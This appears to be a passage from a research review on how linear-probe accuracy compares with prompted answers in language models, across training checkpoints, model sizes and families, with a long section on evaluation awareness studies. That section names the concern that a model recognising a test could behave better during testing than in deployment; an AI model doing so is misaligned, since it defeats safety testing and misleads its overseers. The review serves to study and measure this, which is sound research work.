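Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong digits instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept exact match but used many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled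 emergent appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

The same effect can produce a gap between probing and prompting that shrinks as models grow. Suppose a probe and a model's output both get each token right with probability p, but a study scores the probe on single tokens and the model on whole five-token answers. If p rises from 0.70 to 0.95 with model size, the gap falls from 53 points to 18, even though the probe never finds information that the output lacks.

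This problem affects the results in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026). Billa trained small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as addition and sorting. Billa then fitted probes at the last checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) before each model reached 50% accuracy. The probes scored far higher than the models' answers on every task. But the probes predicted one character at a time, while the models had to get the whole answer right, and Billa warns that the two scores measure different things.

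| Smallest model, just before 50% accuracy | Answer, exact match | Probe, per character |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Odd or even number of ones | 49% | 87% |
| Sorting five numbers | 34% | 98% |

The sum of two two-digit numbers has two or three digits, so a probe that gets 75% of digits right would get between 42% and 56% of whole sums right if its errors were independent. That leaves little or no gap for addition. In the odd-or-even task, the model spells out ODD or EVEN. A probe that picks the first letter at random and then completes the word gets six letters in seven right, or 86%, even if it can't tell odd from even. Of the three tasks, only sorting shows a clear gap, since getting 98% of numbers right would mean getting about 90% of whole answers right.

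### Jumps that remain with a smoother metric

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared checkpoints by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, accuracy improved only once the loss fell below a threshold. The same was true of the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. Both of these can improve gradually while accuracy stays at chance, so the choice of metric alone cannot explain the threshold.

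The threshold does not prove that the knowledge was new either. The probability of the right letter still comes from prompting the model, and it stays near 25% if the model has stored the fact but cannot yet connect it to a letter.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, make a more general version of this point. Training changes both the last hidden state h and the token's output row w, so the token's score changes by

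Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The term Δh · w comes from the change in the hidden state, h · Δw from the change in the output row, and Δh · Δw from the two changing together. The model's output gives only their sum, so we cannot determine from even a continuous score whether the model has encoded something new or learned to read out what it had already encoded.

### When the output learns later than the hidden states

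He et al. separated these causes in Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They used subject-verb agreement prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512 of 143,000 in Pythia 6.9B, a linear probe for whether the subject was singular or plural had nearly reached its highest score, but the model's own preference between singular and plural verbs was still at chance.

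The researchers then kept the hidden states from step 512 and replaced the output matrix with ones from other checkpoints. Performance stayed at chance even with the best of the intermediate matrices. The slow output matrix was therefore only one obstacle, because the hidden states also had to change before the model could use the information.

They also trained four models of 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. The probe and the output predicted how common the next word would be. The early gap between the probe and the output was larger when the matrix learned more slowly. It closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others, and all the models ended with nearly the same loss. Each condition had only one run, but the experiment shows that changing how the output layer is trained can delay an ability without making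 the finished model much worse.

Most of this delay ends early in training. In Pythia, the output matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through, and the models' answers later caught up with the probes on several tasks. An immature output layer therefore poorly explains gaps in fully trained models, such as the one Ye and colleagues found in OLMo 2.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found an even larger early gap in OLMo 3 32B. They showed the model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its hidden states for one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. A probe trained on 288 labelled trials read the same hidden states just before the model answered.

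| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Prompted answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) | 87.2 points |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% | 9.5 points |

Nearly all the improvement in the answers came from better access, because the probe had almost no room to improve. The task is an extreme case, though, because the added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state, and a probe could locate it 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. The model only had to learn how to report the information. The small final gap also depends on where the researchers added the vector. They chose the place that gave the finished model its best score, and when they added the vector six layers later, the model's answers were right only 37.7% of the time.

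Hu and Frank's study, which found that the demand gap shrinks with model size, also tested OLMo 7B at ten training checkpoints. On the last-word task, the direct probability of the right word rose quickly and levelled off, while the prompted probability kept climbing. On the digit patterns, the model improved faster early in training when it chose from a list than when it had to write the answer. The gap between the easier and harder versions of each task changed significantly over training (p < 0.0001 for the last words and p = 0.008 for the digit patterns). A researcher using the harder version would therefore conclude that the same ability appears later in training.

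Hu and Frank left out the grammar task and the trick questions because even the fully trained model did badly on the harder versions. Their result therefore comes from a single training run and covers only tasks where the model's performance on the harder version had begun to approach its performance on the easier one.

### A gap that grows during training

The gap can also widen as a model improves. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models a list pairing names with tasks, then some distracting text, and asked for one name's task. The answer is in the prompt, so this tests whether a model can keep track of information, not whether it has stored a fact. With six pairs, picking a listed task at random is right 16.7% of the time.

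The table shows results for Pythia 1.4B on 400 questions at each of four checkpoints. The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong.

| Training step | Model's answer right | Probe right when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 23% |
| 8,000 | 19.8% | 23% |
| 32,000 | 23.5% | 51% |
| 143,000 | 32.0% | 83% |

The model's answers improved, but the probe improved much more. By the end of training, most of the model's mistakes were on questions for which the probe could find the answer. (The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, so part of the change could come from that choice.)

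With a fixed middle layer, the probe's final accuracy jumped from near chance in the 160M and 410M models to between 0.65 and 0.71 in the models from 1B to 6.9B. Since the probe found almost nothing in the two smaller models, better prompting could hardly have revealed a hidden ability in them. Despite their higher probe accuracy, the 1.4B and 6.9B models both answered only about 32% of the questions correctly in a related test. The gap therefore seems to open between 410M and 1B, with no sign of closing by 6.9B.

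The same study reports a rise in probe accuracy during the training of OLMo 2, but the code that produced those numbers is missing. Nobody can check how the researchers built the questions or chose the probe's layer, so the OLMo 2 results are much weaker evidence than the Pythia ones.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether the probe starts to improve before the output does. They repeated the Pythia 1.4B experiment with new code and every public checkpoint. Probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, output accuracy reached 61%, and the gap grew by about 18 points for each tenfold increase in training. But they found no clear difference in when the two began to rise. They estimated that the output started to improve after 1.15 times as many steps as the probe, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.63. The probe was also already above chance at the first checkpoint, so its true starting point is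 unknown.

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the output may still contain the information, because a shifted threshold can also cause this mismatch. To test whether information was actually lost in Pythia 1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on the last hidden state and another on the output scores, and found no detectable difference between them on the finished model's mistakes. However, the two classifiers were right on only 14% and 18% of those mistakes, about as often as guessing among the six listed tasks would be, so the test gives little evidence about where the information was.

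### When the probe and the output should rise together

Some jumps in ability seem to come from a model learning a new computation. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten training runs at each size. In one test, they gave the model a sequence of digits followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and checked whether it would continue the repetition. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. All the 160M and 410M models did, but at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

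The probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about long answers does not apply, because the answer was a single token and its probability is a continuous measure. Several attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, changed at the same point in training. Some had begun to attend to the previous token or to the digit to be copied.

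Baherwani and colleagues then took the checkpoint just before the jump and gave 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns they would have at the next checkpoint. With this change, the earlier model could do most of what the later one did. The rest of the network was nearly ready, and the missing part was the step that retrieves the right digit from earlier in the prompt.

The study did not use probes, but the mechanism it describes suggests that a probe on the last token would improve together with prompting. Only attention can move the digit from its place in the prompt to the last token, so until the attention heads learn to do this, the probe should do badly too. A probe on the digit's own token would succeed even before then, but it would only show that the digit is in the prompt.

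The timing of a jump varies from run to run, but the order in which skills appear may be more regular. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that this order is stable across model families and that researchers can predict it from the models' internal representations.

A change inside the model that comes before an ability does not necessarily show that the answer was already in the hidden states. Billa measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use, and found that this number falls sharply and then recovers early in training. Models learned easy tasks during the fall and hard tasks after it. In Pythia 2.8B, the recovery came about 49,000 steps before the model could solve a hard logic task. But the same fall and recovery happened in Pythia 410M, whose accuracy on that task peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

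### What finetuning brings out

Finetuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, can bring out an ability in models that fail when prompted. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3B, 7B and 13B parameters on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 3B checkpoints scored at or close to the level of guessing, and the larger models rose above it by the end of training. Snell and colleagues describe this pattern with a formula:

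score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. A model with a loss above E scores at the level of guessing. Finetuning raised E, and more training examples raised it further, so the ability appeared in weaker models.

The researchers used only the finetuned 3B checkpoints to predict the value of E for prompting, and were accurate to within 0.1 on the loss scale for all four benchmarks. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could do this using models trained with about a quarter of the computation that the first successful model needed. Checkpoints that look equally incapable when prompted must therefore differ in some way that finetuning reveals.

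That difference could reflect hidden knowledge or a readiness to learn, since finetuning can teach an ability as well as reveal it. Snell and colleagues do not determine which. E kept moving as they added examples, which gives some support to learning, since a model that lacked only the answer format should need few examples. Probing the same checkpoints before finetuning would test this more directly. If a linear probe scored at chance, there would have been at least no linear representation of the answer for finetuning to reveal.

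Their results give some reason to compare checkpoints with small models, because models of different sizes performed similarly when they had the same pretraining loss, both before and after finetuning. But the similarity may not extend to the output layer at the very start of training, when a checkpoint's output layer is still immature, unlike that of a fully trained small model.

### A simple model of knowledge and access

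An illustration with two quantities shows how the gap can both widen and narrow in the same family. Let k be readable knowledge, measured by the probe's accuracy, and let c be the accuracy from guessing. Access, a, is the share of the readable knowledge above chance that reaches the prompted answer:

prompted accuracy = c + (k − c) × a

The gap is then (k − c) × (1 − a). The numbers below are invented, for yes-or-no questions with c = 0.5.

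| Model (illustration) | Knowledge k | Access a | Prompted accuracy | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.55 | 0 | 50% | 5 | 0.20 |
| Small | 0.75 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 22.5 | 1.00 |
| Large | 0.85 | 0.5 | 67.5% | 17.5 | 1.00 |
| Largest | 0.90 | 0.9 | 86% | 4 | 0.38 |

Knowledge and access both rise with each increase in model size, but the gap widens before it narrows. Testing only the two smaller models would suggest that prompting falls behind as models grow, while testing only the two larger ones would suggest that it catches up. Each finding would be correct for the models tested. The Pythia results from 410M to 1B resemble the start of this table, and Ye and colleagues' results for OLMo 2 from 7B to 32B, without worked examples, resemble the end. In Yan and colleagues' logic puzzles, access stayed at zero while knowledge grew, so the gap widened.

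Prompted accuracy rises by 15 points from the small model to the large one. The extra knowledge would add 1 point if access stayed at 0.1, and the extra access would add 10 if knowledge stayed at 0.75. The remaining 4 points appear only when both rise. This breakdown cannot be worked out from prompted scores alone, because a score of 67.5% could equally come from a model with k = 0.675 and perfect access.

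The formula also gives a rough estimate of access from real scores, as (prompted accuracy − c) / (k − c). For Rubin and colleagues' task, access rises from 0 early in training to 0.89 in the finished model. In the repeated experiment on Pythia 1.4B, it ends at 0.55. These values depend on the researchers' choices as well as the model, since a better probe raises k and a better prompt raises a. The formula holds only if the answer contains no information beyond what the probe can read, so it does not fit answers that follow written reasoning.

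## Does the pattern hold across model families?

The gap between probing and prompting changes with size differently across model families, and in two of them it moves in opposite directions. The clearest dispute is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. This matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than after it. Two studies used nearly the same probe on different models, but one reported a law that covers four families, while the other found no common law across three.

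### A power law across four families

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used 203 pairs of short synthetic prompts that contrast testing with ordinary use. At each layer, they computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for one side of the pairs from the average for the other. They then measured how far along that direction the hidden states lay for 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as a test or as real use. They kept the layer with the best AUROC.

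In instruction-tuned models from 0.27B to 70B parameters, the distance of this AUROC from 0.5 grew with size. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the trend as a power law, which has the form

distance from 0.5 = c × Nᵏ

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. They call the differences between families minor.

There is little evidence for a power law. The study counts 15 models but names only ten outside Qwen2.5: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Of these, only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show a trend of its own. The study draws a smoothed line through the points and gives no value for k. A power law also can't continue indefinitely, because the distance cannot exceed 0.5.

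Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen2.5 out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous. Its scores did not rise with model size, and its best layers were late in the network. They suspected that the models had seen test material during training (contamination). But leaving out a family partly because it breaks the pattern makes the remaining families look more uniform than models in general.

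### Eleven models without a common law

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested Qwen2.5 at six sizes, Gemma 2 at three and Llama 3.2 at two. The probe came from the same 203 pairs, and the 400 test prompts came from the same part of SAD. Manek also showed each model the test prompts and told it to answer "evaluation" or "deployment".

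An AUROC of 0.76 does not mean 76% accuracy, so the table includes a rough conversion to the accuracy a probe would reach with the best cut-off. The conversion assumes the probe's scores have the same normally distributed noise as in the earlier illustration. Depth runs from near 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Converted to accuracy | Prompted accuracy | Depth of best layer |
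|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 65% | 56.0% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 72% | 49.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 72% | 47.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 64% | 59.0% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 69% | 61.5% | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 67% | 58.8% | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 69% | 77.0% | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61% | 61.0% | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 56% | 50.7% | 0.30 |
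| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 79% | 50.8% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 64% | 51.5% | 0.43 |

In Qwen2.5, prompting partly catches up with probing as model size increases. The converted gap is 22 to 24 points at 1.5B and 3B but only 5 to 8 points from 7B upwards. In Gemma 2, prompting loses ground to probing as size increases. At 2B, the raw scores are nearly equal (0.77 and 0.76), but prompting leads by about 8 points after the conversion. The two are level at 9B, and prompting trails by about 5 points at 27B, where both are close to chance. Llama 3.2 1B has the best probe of all the models, but its prompted answers are at chance.

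The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because their main results come from different models. Both found that probe scores did not rise steadily with size in Qwen2.5, the only family they both tested. They disagree about whether Qwen2.5 should count. Manek checked for contamination by giving each model the first 60% of a test prompt and comparing its continuation with the original. The overlap was low in every model, and no higher in Qwen than in the others. The models could still have seen more general writing about AI tests in training.

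Manek's prompted accuracies are each based on 400 prompts and have a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is too large to distinguish the three largest Qwen models from each other, or the scores just below 50% from guessing. Manek used a single prompt wording and scored only the word the model wrote, so a shifted threshold could also have lowered the scores.

Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, and Manek dropped the rest. Counting them as wrong would lower the model's accuracy from 50.8% to about 30%. The probe scored all 400 prompts, so the largest gap in the table compares results from partly different sets of prompts.

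### Why the best layer moves

In both Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, Manek found the best layer near the end in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek suggests that small models may need many layers to assemble surface cues, while large ones may represent the whole prompt more abstractly from early on.

The first layers are an odd place for an abstract representation. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.02 means the first one. Manek reads the hidden state as it enters each layer, and by Manek's numbering the state entering the first layer holds only the identity of a single token. Averaging the probe over the prompt then just averages a fixed score for each token. Such a probe can detect vocabulary common in tests, but nothing that depends on how the words are combined.

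The early peaks seem to be repeatable. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the probe worked best at layer 2 in Qwen2.5 32B, as Manek did, and at layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B. The link with size is less certain. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar probe on many more models. They found that the best layer in Gemma 2 9B was layer 4 of 41, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, whereas Manek found that it was the next-to-last layer.

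The results for Qwen3 14B show how easily the best layer can change. It was layer 33 with reasoning switched off and layer 6 with it switched on, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.68 and 0.70). When two distant layers separate the prompts about equally well, a small change in the prompt is enough to change which one scores higher. In most of the models, AUROC averaged over all layers was close to 0.5, so the direction pointed the wrong way at many layers and the peak was the highest point on an erratic curve.

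### Tests or the look of tests

Tests tend to be formatted differently from ordinary requests, and a probe may respond to the format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained a logistic probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate exam questions from chat requests. When another model rewrote real chat requests in the format of an exam, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect. After training on exam questions and chat requests in both formats, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the chat requests written as exams.

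Manek's direction came from contrasting pairs instead of exam questions, so Devbunova's result does not apply to it directly. But such directions may not carry over well from one set of prompts to another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well several of them predicted a marker that its specially trained model produced on four benchmarks. Their median AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, although one direction reached 0.931 on a single benchmark.

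A low probe score doesn't mean that a model lacks the information. Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic probe on labelled SAD prompts for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out prompts. The best direction from contrasting pairs reached 0.71 on the same task. The labelled probe may have learned the topics and wording of this one dataset, but its score shows how much a linear probe can find there. Gemma 2's probe scores fall with size, perhaps only because a direction from 203 synthetic pairs fits the larger models worse.

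The fall in Gemma 2's prompted scores may also be specific to Manek's test. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify 500 chat transcripts, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B did slightly better than the 9B model (AUROC 0.69 versus 0.68).

### Exceptions on other tasks

Model families also differ on the tasks from earlier sections. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the probe's lead was about four times as large in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama 3 8B. The gap Hu and Frank found on grammar hardly changed with size in Pythia and OLMo. White and Arase's smallest Llama and Qwen models did better with prompting than with direct probability, but their smallest Gemma 4 model did not. Kazei's probe clearly beat the question-only classifiers in Llama 3.2 3B but not in Qwen3 1.7B.

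Results differ just as much between models from the same developer. On two different logic tasks, the gap grew with size in Qwen3.5 but almost closed in Qwen3, so knowing the model family is not enough to predict the trend.

Probe results alone look more uniform across families. Abdelwahab and colleagues report similar patterns in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 for the abstract concepts they studied. They did not compare the probes with prompted answers, so the families could still differ in how well they express these concepts when prompted.

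### Training data, distillation and format

The amount of training data does not explain Gemma 2's results. Google's technical report gives about 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B. The models trained on more tokens did worse on both of Manek's measures.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, is a more plausible cause, because Google used it for the 2B and 9B models but not for the 27B. But prompted accuracy had already dropped from 77% to 61% between the two distilled models. Distillation also seems to preserve much of the information that probes can read. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests carried over from base models to reasoning models made by distillation, although the relevant direction had moved.

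A probe's advantage over simpler methods can be smaller in a distilled model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict whether models would solve programming problems. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.90, against 0.84 for a classifier that saw only the words of the problem. In a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe scored 0.81, slightly below the word classifier's 0.83. The distilled model also reasons at length and solved twice as many problems, so distillation may not be the reason for the difference.

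Problems with the answer format explain Llama 3.2 1B's missing answers but not the difference between Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, because every model in those two families gave a usable answer to every prompt. The input format is harder to rule out because it can affect the probe as well as the answer. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, the default gave a much higher peak AUROC than the other two.

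A shared input format can also suit some versions of a model better than others. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) had models complete patterns such as AAABAAA, given three worked examples and no chat template. Instruction tuning improved Llama 3.1 70B but made the 8B version worse. Among Qwen2.5 base models, accuracy fell from 74.5% at 32B to 54.0% at 72B, while the 14B Phi-4 reached 82.0%. A researcher who compared only one model from each family could easily have attributed any of these differences to size.

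### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version keeps size, architecture and pretraining fixed. On the chat transcripts, Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the AUROC of prompted answers by 0.05 to 0.17. Making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

The probe scores showed no such gain. Nayan and colleagues tested 11 base models alongside a tuned version of each. Tuning lowered the best AUROC in seven and raised it in four, and the average change was close to zero. The table shows some of the pairs, with the best layer in brackets.

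| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.76 (layer 16 of 25) | 0.68 (layer 11) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 (layer 32 of 33) | 0.76 (layer 13) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.70 (layer 46 of 47) | 0.81 (layer 16) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 (layer 12 of 31) | 0.72 (layer 12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.77 (layer 14 of 15) | 0.86 (layer 6) |

In the tuned Gemma 3 models, the probe improves with size, as Chaudhary and colleagues found. In the base models, it is best at 4B and worst at 12B. Chaudhary and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their law may not apply to base models. Tuning also moved the best layer of every Gemma 3 model forward, by 19 layers at 4B and 30 at 12B, shifts as large as those Manek attributes to size. Manek does not state which versions the study used. The Llama results closely match those for Nayan and colleagues' tuned models, but the Gemma 2 9B result matches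 neither version.

If tuning improves the prompted answers but barely changes the probe's performance, the gap should narrow. We can't tell by how much from Nayan and colleagues' results, because they prompted models about chat transcripts but scored the probes on SAD.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed OLMo 3 through its training stages at 7B and 32B. A probe could already separate tests from real use in the base models. The probe improved after supervised tuning and changed little afterwards. The models seldom remarked on being tested, but did so more often after tuning. An automatic judge found at least a weak sign of awareness in 0.5% of the 7B base model's replies and in 3.7% after supervised tuning. At 32B, the share rose from 0.9% to 3.4%, and to 6.1% in the final reasoning model. Nobody asked these models whether they were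 being tested, so the low rates don't measure how well they would have answered.

Tuning can also widen the gap. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models from four developers, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their tuned versions. The models had to say whether a German text was by a human or an AI. Converted to AUROC, the probes' median scores were about 0.83 on short chat messages, 0.97 on newspaper articles and above 0.99 on textbook summaries. (Classifiers that counted words did as well or better, so the cues were not subtle.)

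The models' answers were often near chance, and tuning made them worse on average in all six models, though only slightly in the two OLMo models. On the textbook summaries, the AUROC of Gemma 3 12B's answers fell from 0.88 to 0.68. On the newspaper articles, Qwen3 8B's fell from 0.40 to 0.24, which means that it usually scored the human text as more AI-like than the AI text, a ranking that a shifted threshold cannot produce.

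Laubrock then copied hidden states between the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. From the middle layers onward, copying the states of the text itself did not change the answers. Copying the states of the tokens after the text, which contained the question and the cue for the answer, transferred much or all of the difference in answers between the two versions. In these two models, tuning had mainly changed how the model uses the text to answer the question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice exams, where tuning left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged but strengthened the components that carry an opinion stated in the prompt.

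In another task, Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes were almost perfect in every model. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 also answered perfectly. Several other base models used little of the information that the probes could read, but tuning corrected their answers.

A small part of the tuning data can change a model's prompted score on a task, and even its sign. Laubrock tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. The extra examples improved the answers on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on chat messages, where the cues that mark AI news tend to mark human writing. Probe results on the text itself changed little. Developers choose different tuning data, which may explain some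 of the differences between families. This is the only explanation for those differences that an experiment has tested directly, though in a single model.

### Families and sizes without a comparison

Llama 3.1 70B is the largest model in any of these studies of evaluation awareness, and Manek compared probing with prompting only up to 32B. Among the 2026 models, Heidari and colleagues tested Gemma 4 only at 31B. Yan and colleagues compared the two methods in Qwen3.5 from 2B to 9B, but only on logic puzzles. Mistral is compared only at 7B.

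The evidence is weakest for mixture-of-experts models. Chaudhary and colleagues plotted one, GPT-OSS-20B, at 20 billion parameters, although it uses fewer than 4 billion for any one token. They acknowledge that such models make scaling trends hard to establish. Linear probes seem to work in these models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict how hard people find maths problems, and the rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.84 in GPT-OSS-20B, nearly the same as the 0.85 to 0.87 in two ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Boppana and colleagues probed the 671B DeepSeek-R1, but their smaller models had a different architecture. None of these studies compares probing with prompting at several sizes of one mixture-of-experts family, so it is unknown whether the gap in such models follows the total number of parameters or the number in use.
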